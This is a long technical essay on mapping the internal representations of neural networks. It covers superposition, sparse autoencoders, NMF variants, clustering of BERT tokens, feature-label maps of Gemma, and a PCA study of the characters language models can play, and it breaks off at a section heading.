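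Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training forces the explanations to be true. They advise trusting themes more than details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, and confirming anything important with another method. In their NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. They also found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

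This advice suits a map fairly well, because a region's label only needs to name a theme. A mapmaker could explain many of the vectors in a cell separately and keep only what the explanations share, which would also avoid using the verbaliser on an average of vectors. It is not yet known whether agreement among vectors from different texts indicates truth as reliably as agreement among neighbouring tokens in one text.

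## Are there too many features for a few dimensions?

The components of a factorisation are meant to be the features that the model itself represents, whereas a label on a map only has to name a theme. There may be too many features for PCA to find, because PCA returns perpendicular directions and a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so if it represents 10,000 features, PCA will miss most of them however much text the researcher collects.

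According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. Sharkey and colleagues consider superposition a key reason researchers moved from PCA and NMF to sparse dictionaries.

### How many directions fit?

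Suppose a model can tolerate a cosine of up to ε between any two of its directions. For two random directions in d dimensions, the probability of a larger cosine, positive or negative, is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is less than N² exp(−dε²/2). This is less than 1 whenever

N < exp(dε²/4),

and then at least one set of N directions has no bad pairs. For a fixed ε, the number of directions therefore grows exponentially with d. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives a bound of the same form by a different route.

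With ε = 0.1, which allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-7B and about 22 trillion in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. For 768 dimensions it guarantees only six, far fewer than the 768 perpendicular directions that fit there. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, therefore used a computer search that started from random directions and moved them apart. The search fitted 8,000 directions into 768 dimensions, with no cosine between any two above 0.082.

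The directions have to fit in the space, and later layers also have to be able to read the features. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, but every other active feature adds a little interference. In Luisto's set, 50 other features, each at strength 1, could contribute as much as 50 × 0.082 = 4.1, far more than the feature's own signal of 1. If the signs of these contributions vary at random, they mostly cancel, and the total interference is typically about 0.25.

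In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions keep this interference small. If there are m features and at most k are active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature with a fixed dot product, and nearly that many are necessary. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. A model can therefore store a very large number of features, but only if few are active at once. That condition seems plausible for language, since any one passage covers very few of the things people write about.

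### Why a network would share dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, shows why storing two features in one dimension can reduce error. In its example, a network has a single number in which to store two features. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores only the first and always guesses that the second is off, its expected squared error is p. If the first feature instead adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, the network is wrong only when both are on and cancel out, so its expected squared error is 2p². When p is 0.01, sharing the number reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

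Elhage and colleagues found that training can lead to such arrangements. Their network compressed five features of differing importance into two dimensions and was trained to recover them with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

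### Three features in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to defeat PCA. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, each equally often and always at strength 1. The data then consist of three points, and their mean is (0, 0). The first coordinate has variance (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½, the second has variance (0 + ¾ + ¾)/3 = ½, and their covariance is zero. The covariance matrix is therefore

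S = ½ I,

where I is the identity matrix. For every vector a of length 1, the variance a′Sa is ½, so PCA has no preferred direction. In a real sample, chance differences in how often each feature occurs would break the tie, so the result would say nothing about the features. PCA's two components are also perpendicular, whereas no two of the features are.

A dictionary with entries w₁, w₂ and w₃ describes every point with a single entry. Taking the dot product of the point with each entry and setting negative results to zero identifies the right one. For the point (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues note that this works however strong the active feature is.

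It works less well when features are active together. If the first two both have strength 1, the same procedure finds both but gives each a strength of ½. If all three are equally active, their vectors add up to (0, 0), which no decoder can distinguish from an input with no active features.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

In the example, the directions were known. In a real model they are not, so an SAE has to learn them from activation vectors. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. For an activation vector x,

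f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line, the encoder, computes one weight for every dictionary entry. The second, the decoder, adds up the entries in those proportions to rebuild the vector. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts both parts by gradient steps to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions could rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. In the three-feature example, (1, 0) equals w₁ and also equals 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active entry. Training usually fixes the length of each direction, because longer directions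 would otherwise allow smaller weights and lower the penalty without reducing the number of active entries.

The penalty also shrinks weights that should be large. If the correct weight is 1, the loss for a learned weight f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE learns 0.9. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest weights for each vector, setting the rest to zero. TopK rebuilt vectors more accurately than SAEs with the penalty, for the same number of nonzero weights.

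Unlike PCA, an SAE can find more directions than there are dimensions. NMF has no strict limit, but once it has as many components as neurons, it can fit the data perfectly by making each neuron its own component. A more meaningful set of components could not improve the fit.

### What the dictionaries cost and miss

Gao and colleagues trained the dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's width, but for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an SAE that size would have about 130 billion parameters, nearly 20 times as many as LLaMA-7B. Without precautions, up to 90% of entries stopped activating during training and became useless, although Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary.

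To measure what the dictionary had missed, they replaced the activation vectors in one layer of GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the layer to zero. Zeroing a layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well on that measure.

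The problem persists in newer work. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found that an existing SAE raised the prediction loss of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 0.198. Their alternative is a diffusion model, which learns what activation vectors look like by removing noise from them. When they mixed vectors half-and-half with noise and had the diffusion model clean them up, the loss rose by only 0.051. The comparison favors the diffusion model, because it starts from a noisy copy of the whole vector, while an SAE has to represent each vector with a few active entries. Still, the result suggests that a sparse description loses information that the Llama model uses.

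A linear formula can predict much of an SAE's error, including its direction, from the original vector, according to work by Engels and others that Sharkey and colleagues cite. SAEs may therefore be missing whole kinds of structure. Some of the loss may also come from the encoder. Garg and colleagues show that reading features with a dot product, a constant and a simple cutoff is hardly more powerful than using the dot product alone. An SAE's encoder has this form, so it may misread a vector with many active features even when a better decoder could separate them.

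The entries an SAE learns may not match the model's features. In feature splitting, several narrow entries replace one broad entry. For example, *Tree SAE* (2026) describes separate entries for commas and question marks without a general entry for punctuation. Larger dictionaries split features more. In feature absorption, a broad entry develops exceptions. Suppose one entry represents female names and another represents "Lily". Using both for "Lily" requires two active entries, so training favours building the female-name information into the "Lily" entry. The female-name entry then responds to every female name except "Lily". *C²R* (2026) reports earlier findings of absorption in hundreds of SAEs and proposes a change to the training objective that reduces both splitting and absorption.

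Someone making a map therefore can't treat the number of entries as a count of the model's features, or the entries as a complete list of them. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. Some concepts also don't fit into a list of separate directions. Shi and colleagues cite examples that vary along a curve or take up several dimensions, which such a list breaks into pieces without showing how the pieces fit together.

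Opinion on SAEs is now divided. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAEs a lower priority. SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline on one task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical commentary. That task tested detection of a property chosen in advance, and SAEs might still be useful for discovering properties nobody thought to look for. Other groups continue to train them, as the 2026 papers show.

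### Does superposition rule out a layout?

The argument against PCA applies to factorisations but not to layouts, which don't try to recover directions. In the three-feature example, a plot of the data shows three separate clumps, one for each feature, even though PCA can't identify any of them. A layout can also show a large number of features. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses UMAP to lay out 16,384 SAE features.

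Layouts of activation vectors have a different problem because several features are usually active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. With 1,000 features and 10 active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible patterns. A token in an angry French email about a train might belong near other angry text, other French text or other text about trains, and a two-dimensional layout can't always put it near all three. Superposition doesn't cause this problem, which would remain even if every feature had its own dimension. Activation atlases have the same problem.

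### Do image networks have fewer features?

Image classifiers also show signs of superposition. For example, one detector in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to both baseballs and sharks' mouths. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives superposition as a reason for using SAEs on an image model. If superposition alone made global maps impractical, they should have been rare for image networks too.

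But a neuron with several meanings is only weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features in perpendicular directions, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, though there are still only two features in two dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) adds that such neurons can also arise by chance during training. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

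The problem may still be worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons with one clear meaning are fairly easy to find in some image networks but seem rare in large language models. InceptionV1's output layer computes scores for 1,000 classes from a vector of 1,024 numbers, so each class could have its own perpendicular direction. The smallest GPT-2 computes scores for 50,257 tokens from 768 numbers, so its output directions can't all be perpendicular.

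But tokens are not features, and their embeddings don't look nearly perpendicular. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between token embeddings in the smallest GPT-2. The tokens could be combinations of a smaller number of shared properties, such as "plural" or "French". We can also infer little from the output about the middle layers, which are the ones people usually want to map.

More direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active entries. We would expect this if more capable models represent more features, although they may also have more structure that SAEs describe badly. The study didn't compare text with images.

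### One class at a time

Part of the contrast comes from what researchers use the methods for. Zhang and colleagues factorised a classifier's vectors for one ImageNet class at a time, and 30 components were enough to preserve most of its accuracy. That is far fewer than the 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's last layer, so the limit on the number of directions never mattered. Thirty components for each of 1,000 classes would make 30,000, which is more than the layer has neurons and almost twice the number of features that Hussein and colleagues plotted. Many of these components would be near-duplicates, though, because dozens of dog breeds have similar ears.

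Per-class factorisation avoids the problem of too many features by narrowing the data. This should also be possible for text. Factorising a language model's vectors for recipes alone, or for legal contracts, would probably require far fewer components than factorising its vectors for a sample of the whole internet. But ImageNet is already divided into classes that the network was trained to recognise, whereas someone working with text has to choose the divisions.

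Whether a short summary is enough also depends on its purpose. A few prominent components can explain why a network labelled an astronaut "shovel". But someone checking a language model for hidden deception may be looking for a feature that is active on one token in 10,000. If that feature has strength 1 when active and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p) with p = 0.0001, or about 0.0001. PCA would therefore rank it far below common features such as punctuation, even if it had a dimension to itself. People looking for such rare features have good reason to prefer a huge dictionary to a short summary.

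A shortened dictionary can't be complete, exact and sparse all at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers models whose features occur in every combination, up to some maximum number at a time. It proves that if a dictionary has even one entry fewer than the true set and still describes every input perfectly, it must use at least twice as many entries for some inputs.

But a map doesn't need to be exact, and superposition doesn't prevent a coarse map of themes. The features in the three-feature example occurred one at a time and equally often, but features in real text don't. Words about courts, contracts and judges tend to occur together, so their features should produce more variance in some directions than in others. PCA could pick up that shared variation as a broad legal theme without separating the features within it. Superposition is still a strong reason not to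 treat the resulting component as one of the model's own features.

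## Is the obstacle the text, or the kind of model?

Language models differ from image classifiers such as InceptionV1 in more than the number of features. They process text instead of images, produce open-ended output instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, and are transformers, whose activations can be negative, instead of convolutional networks. Any of these differences could help explain why global maps are rare for language models. Some models differ from InceptionV1 in only one or two of these ways, so they help separate the effects of each difference.

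| Model | Input | Output | Negative activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | images | one of 1,000 classes | no |
| Image transformer | images | often a class | yes |
| Text classifier built on a transformer | text | one of a few classes | yes |
| Image generator | a prompt or random noise | an image | usually |
| Language model | text | the next token | yes |

### A text classifier

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, adapted CRAFT to text. Their main model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after fine-tuning (further training on one task) to judge whether a review is positive. The method has five steps:

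1. Collect texts that the model assigns to one class and cut them into excerpts, which play the role of CRAFT's image crops. An excerpt can be a clause, a sentence of at least six words or the whole text.
2. Run the excerpts through the model and record the activations in the layer just before the output.
3. Factorise these activations with NMF.
4. Rank the components by their total Sobol index, as CRAFT does.
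5. Remove one word or clause at a time from a text, keep the components fixed, and compute the text's weights again. The drop in a component's weight is that word's influence on it.

If a component's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when "hilarious" is removed, for example, the word's influence on that component is 0.7.

Step 3 needs non-negative activations, which RoBERTa doesn't produce. Jourdan and colleagues therefore added a ReLU inside the small network that turns RoBERTa's vector into a class. The ReLU has to be there during training, so this fix won't work on a finished model someone else has released.

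On film reviews, three components dominated the importance scores for each class. For the positive class, Jourdan and colleagues named two of them "the favorite movie" and "technically good/interesting movie", and the third was for good comedies and family films. Removing components in order of Sobol importance changed the class score faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than removing them in reverse order.

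They also used beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The model learned only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3 out of 5. For each aspect, the team looked for the component that best picked out the marked passages. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, when the team used 20 components. ConRAT is a 2021 model designed to produce its own explanations.

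| Aspect | COCKATIEL | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 40.9 |

COCKATIEL's lead came from higher recall (58.4 against 39.7), while its precision was slightly lower (40.6 against 43.8). The team chose the best component for each aspect using the same 994 reviews on which they scored it, which inflates the result. Fel and colleagues had tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people predict the model's behaviour, but the COCKATIEL team left that test for later.

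Text, then, does not stop NMF from finding readable components. The experiment is weaker evidence about transformers, because COCKATIEL factorises a layer where the model has already condensed each excerpt into a single vector, which an added ReLU makes non-negative. That layer is much like the last layer of a ResNet, and the experiment did not examine the transformer's middle layers. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, later used the same strategy to find and remove concepts that help predict a sensitive attribute from a transformer's vectors.

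### The same text with a different task

BERT learns by filling in missing words, so before fine-tuning it has no classes. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) mapped its representations anyway, by clustering. The study kept about 210,000 of the about 5 million tokens in 250,000 news sentences, leaving out grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times.

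Each token's vector starts as its own cluster. The program then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster's mean. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ vectors with means m₁ and m₂, the increase is

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × ‖m₁ − m₂‖².

The merging stops at 1,000 clusters per layer. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Two clusters of decimal numbers looked alike, but one contained percentages and the other sums of money. Another cluster grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", which suggests a bias that BERT learned from its training text. Only 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech would have missed most of them.

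This is a global map of a layer in a text transformer without classes, so none of the three changes makes such a map impossible. But the map covers only about 4% of the tokens in the sample, and people who look for a shared meaning may find one that the model doesn't use. The algorithm's memory use also grows with the square of the number of vectors. It needs about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors, so a million would need about 10 TB.

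Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, came closest to isolating the effect of the task. They clustered the vectors of three models, including BERT, on the same text before and after fine-tuning. In the original BERT, at most 23% of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning to label parts of speech, the figure reached about 84%. After fine-tuning on sentiment, it fell below 5% in the final layers.

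After fine-tuning on sentiment, the upper layers also had clusters in which at least 95% of the words came from sentences of one class, positive or negative. The original models had none. Fine-tuning to detect hate speech had a similar effect, but when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the clusters did not match the labels. Durrani and colleagues suggest that single words often indicate sentiment, whereas the sentence-pair task depends on how the two sentences relate. A list of classes therefore helps label a map mainly when each class has recognisable elements, such as the windows, cranes and water of "fireboat".

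They tested the sentiment clusters by putting words from them in front of other sentences. Words from the five most effective clusters for each class changed BERT's answer in 41 to 45% of cases, much like the image patches that Carter and colleagues chose from their activation atlases. One model classified up to 91.5% of harmless sentences as hate speech when they were preceded by words from toxic clusters, but words from non-toxic clusters never had the opposite effect. Not every change is a mistake, since putting "awful" in front of a mildly positive sentence arguably makes it negative.

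A later extension, *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), also clusters the vectors that a text classifier uses to represent whole sentences. A cluster can then contain words, sentences or both, which ties regions of the map more closely to the model's decisions.

### Images in a transformer

Image transformers still take images as input and often still sort them into classes, but their activations can be negative. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* that transformers typically use the GELU function instead of ReLU, and GELU lets through some negative values, which plain NMF can't reproduce.

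Two relaxations avoid the problem. With one activation vector per row of A, they are

semi-NMF: A ≈ UW, with no negative entry in U but either sign allowed in W

convex NMF: A ≈ UGA, with no negative entry in U or G, and each row of G adding up to 1.

In convex NMF the components are the rows of GA, so each one is a weighted average of real activation vectors.

For the vectors (2, −1), (4, −2) and (−1, 3), the closest plain NMF can get to the −1 in the first vector is 0. Semi-NMF can reproduce all three vectors exactly, using the components (2, −1) and (−1, 3) with weights (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Convex NMF can use the average of the first two vectors, (3, −1.5), together with (−1, 3). The weights on the first component are then ⅔, 1⅓ and 0.

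A drawback of the relaxations is that signed components can cancel one another. For example, adding (2, −1) and (−1, 3) gives (1, 2), in which neither pattern is easy to see. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether the components are still readable.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, used plain NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for image transformers, with ten components for each ImageNet class. In a small transformer, one "strawberry" component responded to mixed fruit. The team tried to predict its weights from a ResNet50's activations and largely failed, which suggests that the ResNet50 had no equivalent. Replacing the real weights with these poor predictions noticeably changed the transformer's class scores, so the component mattered to the output.

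Kowal and colleagues applied convex NMF to video models. In one that tracks objects even when they are hidden, early layers had components for position, middle layers for containers and collisions, and late layers for following the hidden object.

They did run into a second problem with transformers. Removing one component hardly affected the output, because attention layers tolerate small disturbances. So they removed large random sets of components, thousands of times, and averaged each component's effect over the sets that included it. They also used these averages to rank attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Removing the least important heads from a model that recognises actions raised its accuracy by 4.3% and cut its computation by a third.

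So the move to transformers makes factorisation and testing more awkward, but the fixes are fairly simple.

### A language model without classes

Ecco set negative activations to zero to use NMF on language models. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) kept them and used semi-NMF to factorise the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and the smallest GPT-2 into 100 to 400 components. Their paper, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, is the current version of *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*.

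During the fitting, the program keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each component (5% for GPT-2) and sets the rest to zero. For Llama this leaves about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. If z is a component and V is the matrix through which the MLP layer writes to the residual stream, the component's effect on the stream is the direction

f = Vz.

This ties each component to particular neurons and a particular change in the stream. The weights also show which tokens in the sample each component helped rebuild, so a researcher can look up examples directly.

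To test whether the components detect concepts, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each one from the text that activated it most. They then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the components responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. Public SAEs did about as well, and SAEs that the team trained on the same small sample with the same number of entries did worse.

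They also tested steering, which means adding a component to the activations while the model writes. The model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and, separately, on how well it expressed the concept. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average vector of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept. Even so, in the best of five layers in Llama, the combined score averaged only about 0.45 out of 2.

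The components also revealed some structure that a list of SAE entries doesn't show. The components for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons. When the team amplified this core in GPT-2 Large, the scores of all seven day names rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores of most of the other days.

This is not a map of Llama, however, because the components came from 200 sentences that GPT-4o mini wrote to illustrate 20 chosen concepts. The comparison with SAEs is also uneven. The public SAEs were trained on general text, and the team sampled 100 of their entries at random. The matched SAEs were trained on far less data than SAEs normally need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations but that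 systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

### A thousand classes or fifty thousand tokens

Shafran and colleagues needed a substitute for class labels. For later layers, they applied the logit lens to each component's direction, then had GPT-4o mini write a description from the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. An atlas of a language model could label its cells the same way, using the next tokens that each cell makes more likely.

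Tokens make worse labels than ImageNet classes, partly because there are so many of them. An ImageNet class such as "fireboat" describes a whole photograph, but the next token in a recipe is often "the" or a comma, which doesn't describe the recipe. Several tokens can also mean nearly the same thing, such as "dog" and "Dog".

The classes also divide up the data. ImageNet's training set has about 1,300 photographs per class, enough to factorise each class separately. Kondapaneni and colleagues did this for all 1,000 classes of a ResNet50 in about 33 minutes on one GPU. At the same two seconds each, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would take a manageable 28 hours, but words are very unevenly distributed. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The most common token would make up almost 9% of a text, while the 10,000th most common would appear about nine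 times in a million tokens, too few to factorise.

The approach works for one common token at a time. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) studies a model that takes in images and writes text. It collects images for which the model produces a chosen token and factorises the corresponding vectors with semi-NMF, adding a penalty so that few components are active for any one image. In effect, this treats the generator as a classifier with a single class. The components help explain why the model produces that token, which someone has to choose in advance.

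### Image models without classes

An image generator also works with pictures, but it has no list of classes. It produces pixels, so it has no "streetcar" score to which a researcher could attribute an activation vector, and people can ask it for almost anything. Kowal and colleagues similarly argue that nobody knows in advance which concepts a video model represents, and that labelling enough footage would be hard even with a list. They instead discovered components without labels and ranked them by their effect on the model's performance, which for the tracking model is measured without classes. Shafran and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which James Oldfield and others found parts and appearances in GANs, an older type of image generator.

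The lack of classes therefore doesn't prevent factorisation, in images or in text, but it removes three things that made image classifiers convenient to map: a natural way to divide the data, ready-made labels, and a small set of outputs on which to test each component. COCKATIEL had all three and transferred to text with little change. Shafran and colleagues had to choose their own topics, generate their own labels and use another language model as the judge. Of the three changes, these cases suggest that the change in task matters most, though the lack of icons for text is a separate problem.

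The evidence is uneven, because the text classifiers were small and had only a few classes. A classifier that sorts documents into a thousand categories would be a fairer match for InceptionV1. Counting how often researchers map image generators would show whether maps are also rare for image models without classes. Negative activations would be easier to rule out as the obstacle, because Meta's OPT language models use ReLU in their MLP layers, so plain NMF works there without correction. If researchers map OPT no more often than Llama, negative activations can't be what holds them back.

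## What have global maps of language models found?

Few global maps of language models are made the way an activation atlas is. Some show the features in an SAE's dictionary, so each point is something the model can represent rather than a piece of input text. Others start from inputs that researchers wrote to differ in one respect, such as the character the model is playing or the age of a patient.

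### Maps of learned features

In October 2025, Hussein and colleagues at Google published a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They arranged the features with UMAP, coloured the regions using a clustering algorithm, and used a language model to name the regions. Visitors can hover over a point to read its label, or search for a feature.

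The clearest finding is that many of the features concern programming and code, which Hussein and colleagues think reflects the model's training data. This finding is hard to interpret because every feature gets one point however often it is active, so a feature for a rare error message takes up as much room as one for commas. This helps anyone looking for rare features, but the size of a region doesn't show how much the model uses the features in it. The SAE may also have split code into narrower features than it did other subjects.

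The article doesn't specify what UMAP received as input. Neighbouring features have similar effects on the residual stream if the input was their directions, but only similar descriptions if it was the text of their labels. The article shows that amplifying a "cats" feature changes what the model writes, but this tests a single feature and not the arrangement of the map.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, explicitly used the labels. Their tool covers the residual stream in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, and builds each layer's map as follows:

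1. Take the label that GPT-4o mini wrote for each feature, which Neuronpedia provides.
2. Use an OpenAI embedding model to turn each label into a vector of 3,072 numbers.
3. Lay out these vectors with UMAP.
4. Group the features into 10, 30 and 90 clusters, and name each cluster by its most distinctive words.

When a user types in a concept, the tool recommends a layer, highlights the features whose labels are most similar to the concept, and pins the concept's place on the map. Gemma's activation vectors affect positions on the map only through the labels.

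In one example, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage that strongly activated it was about a factory, so the feature responds to the word "plant" even when the word doesn't mean vegetation. The user then gave Gemma a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature made Gemma use more botanical words, and suppressing it made Gemma write more about the surroundings and the narrator's feelings.

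In another example, the layout helped a user who had found a feature for superheroes notice a second feature close to it on the map. In tests, the second feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not to Hercules or to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. A simple search for similar labels might have found the second feature too. Twelve computer science students rated the map view 4.5 out of 5 on average for showing how features are distributed, but they had no other tool to compare it with.

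A flat map of tens of thousands of points is cluttered. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, March 2026) therefore introduced *Concept Explorer*, a tool whose map has several levels. The tool links features with similar labels and takes random walks along the links. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and the top level shows only those. When a user selects a landmark, the tool lays out the features around it.

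One map covers 36,864 features from one MLP layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini labeled each feature based on the 16 passages that activated it most. Zooming in on the punctuation landmark revealed features for the ends of sentences and, among them, a rare feature for dashes and list markers. Another landmark contained 20 features for programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators.

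Some of this structure may come from the labelling process. The prompt to GPT-5 mini put double angle brackets around each token that activated the feature, and several labels describe the brackets as if they were part of the original text. One label, for example, mentions tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The prompt may therefore partly explain the place of the placeholder-marker features on the map. Marcílio-Jr and Eler report no experiments that change a feature and observe the effect on the model.

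Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave UMAP the SAE's directions instead of the labels. They compared two classifiers that detect suicide risk in Reddit posts, one of which was also trained on synthetic posts about neglected topics. They assigned each feature to the topic where its average activation was highest. The synthetic posts made features for immigration, family problems and financial crises more distinct. They also measured the cosine distance between the average representation of posts about a topic and that of unrelated posts, so that they didn't rely on the map alone. They did not test whether the features affect the classifiers' decisions.

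Another problem with placing features by their labels is that the labels may miss what several features have in common. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the first in a 2026 series of articles from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a set of vectors for words that rhyme with "-ore". The set runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". An SAE needs 23 features to rebuild it. Their labels mention words beginning with "Port", statistical correlation, the names of parties in legal opinions and the geometry of triangles, but none mentions rhyme. A map based on labels would probably scatter these features.

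### A map of the characters a model can play

Companies train chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant, but the underlying models can also play a pirate or an oracle. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They followed these steps:

1. Work with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from "editor" and "jester" to "ghost" and "hive".
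2. Write five instructions for each role, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
3. Have the model answer every question under every instruction, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
4. Have another language model judge whether each response fully plays the role, partly plays it, or doesn't play it, and discard the last group.
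5. Average the residual stream in the middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining responses.
6. Subtract the mean of all the role vectors and run PCA.

A role could produce two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, provided that each had at least ten responses. Most of the variation between the vectors fits into a few components, especially in Gemma:

| Model | Role vectors | Components that cover 70% of the variance | Least possible share of the first |
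|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 3.7% |

The last column follows from the one before it because the first component is always the largest. If four components cover 70%, the first must cover at least a quarter of that, or 17.5%.

In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan", to sober professional ones, such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant". Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role's vector lined up with this component, and the scores correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The second component matched well between Qwen and Llama (0.89), but Gemma's was different. In Qwen and Llama, it runs from collective beings such as "swarm" to individuals such as "teenager". Gemma's third component had almost nothing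 in common with the other two models' third components.

Lu and colleagues then asked the same questions without assigning a role, and placed the model's default character on the map. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the default character was 0.03 from one end of the first component and somewhere in the middle of each of the next nine. The first component therefore seems to measure how much a character resembles the default Assistant.

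They defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default character's average vector minus the average of the role vectors. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend this definition because the first component may not match the Assistant in every model.

### Does the axis affect behaviour?

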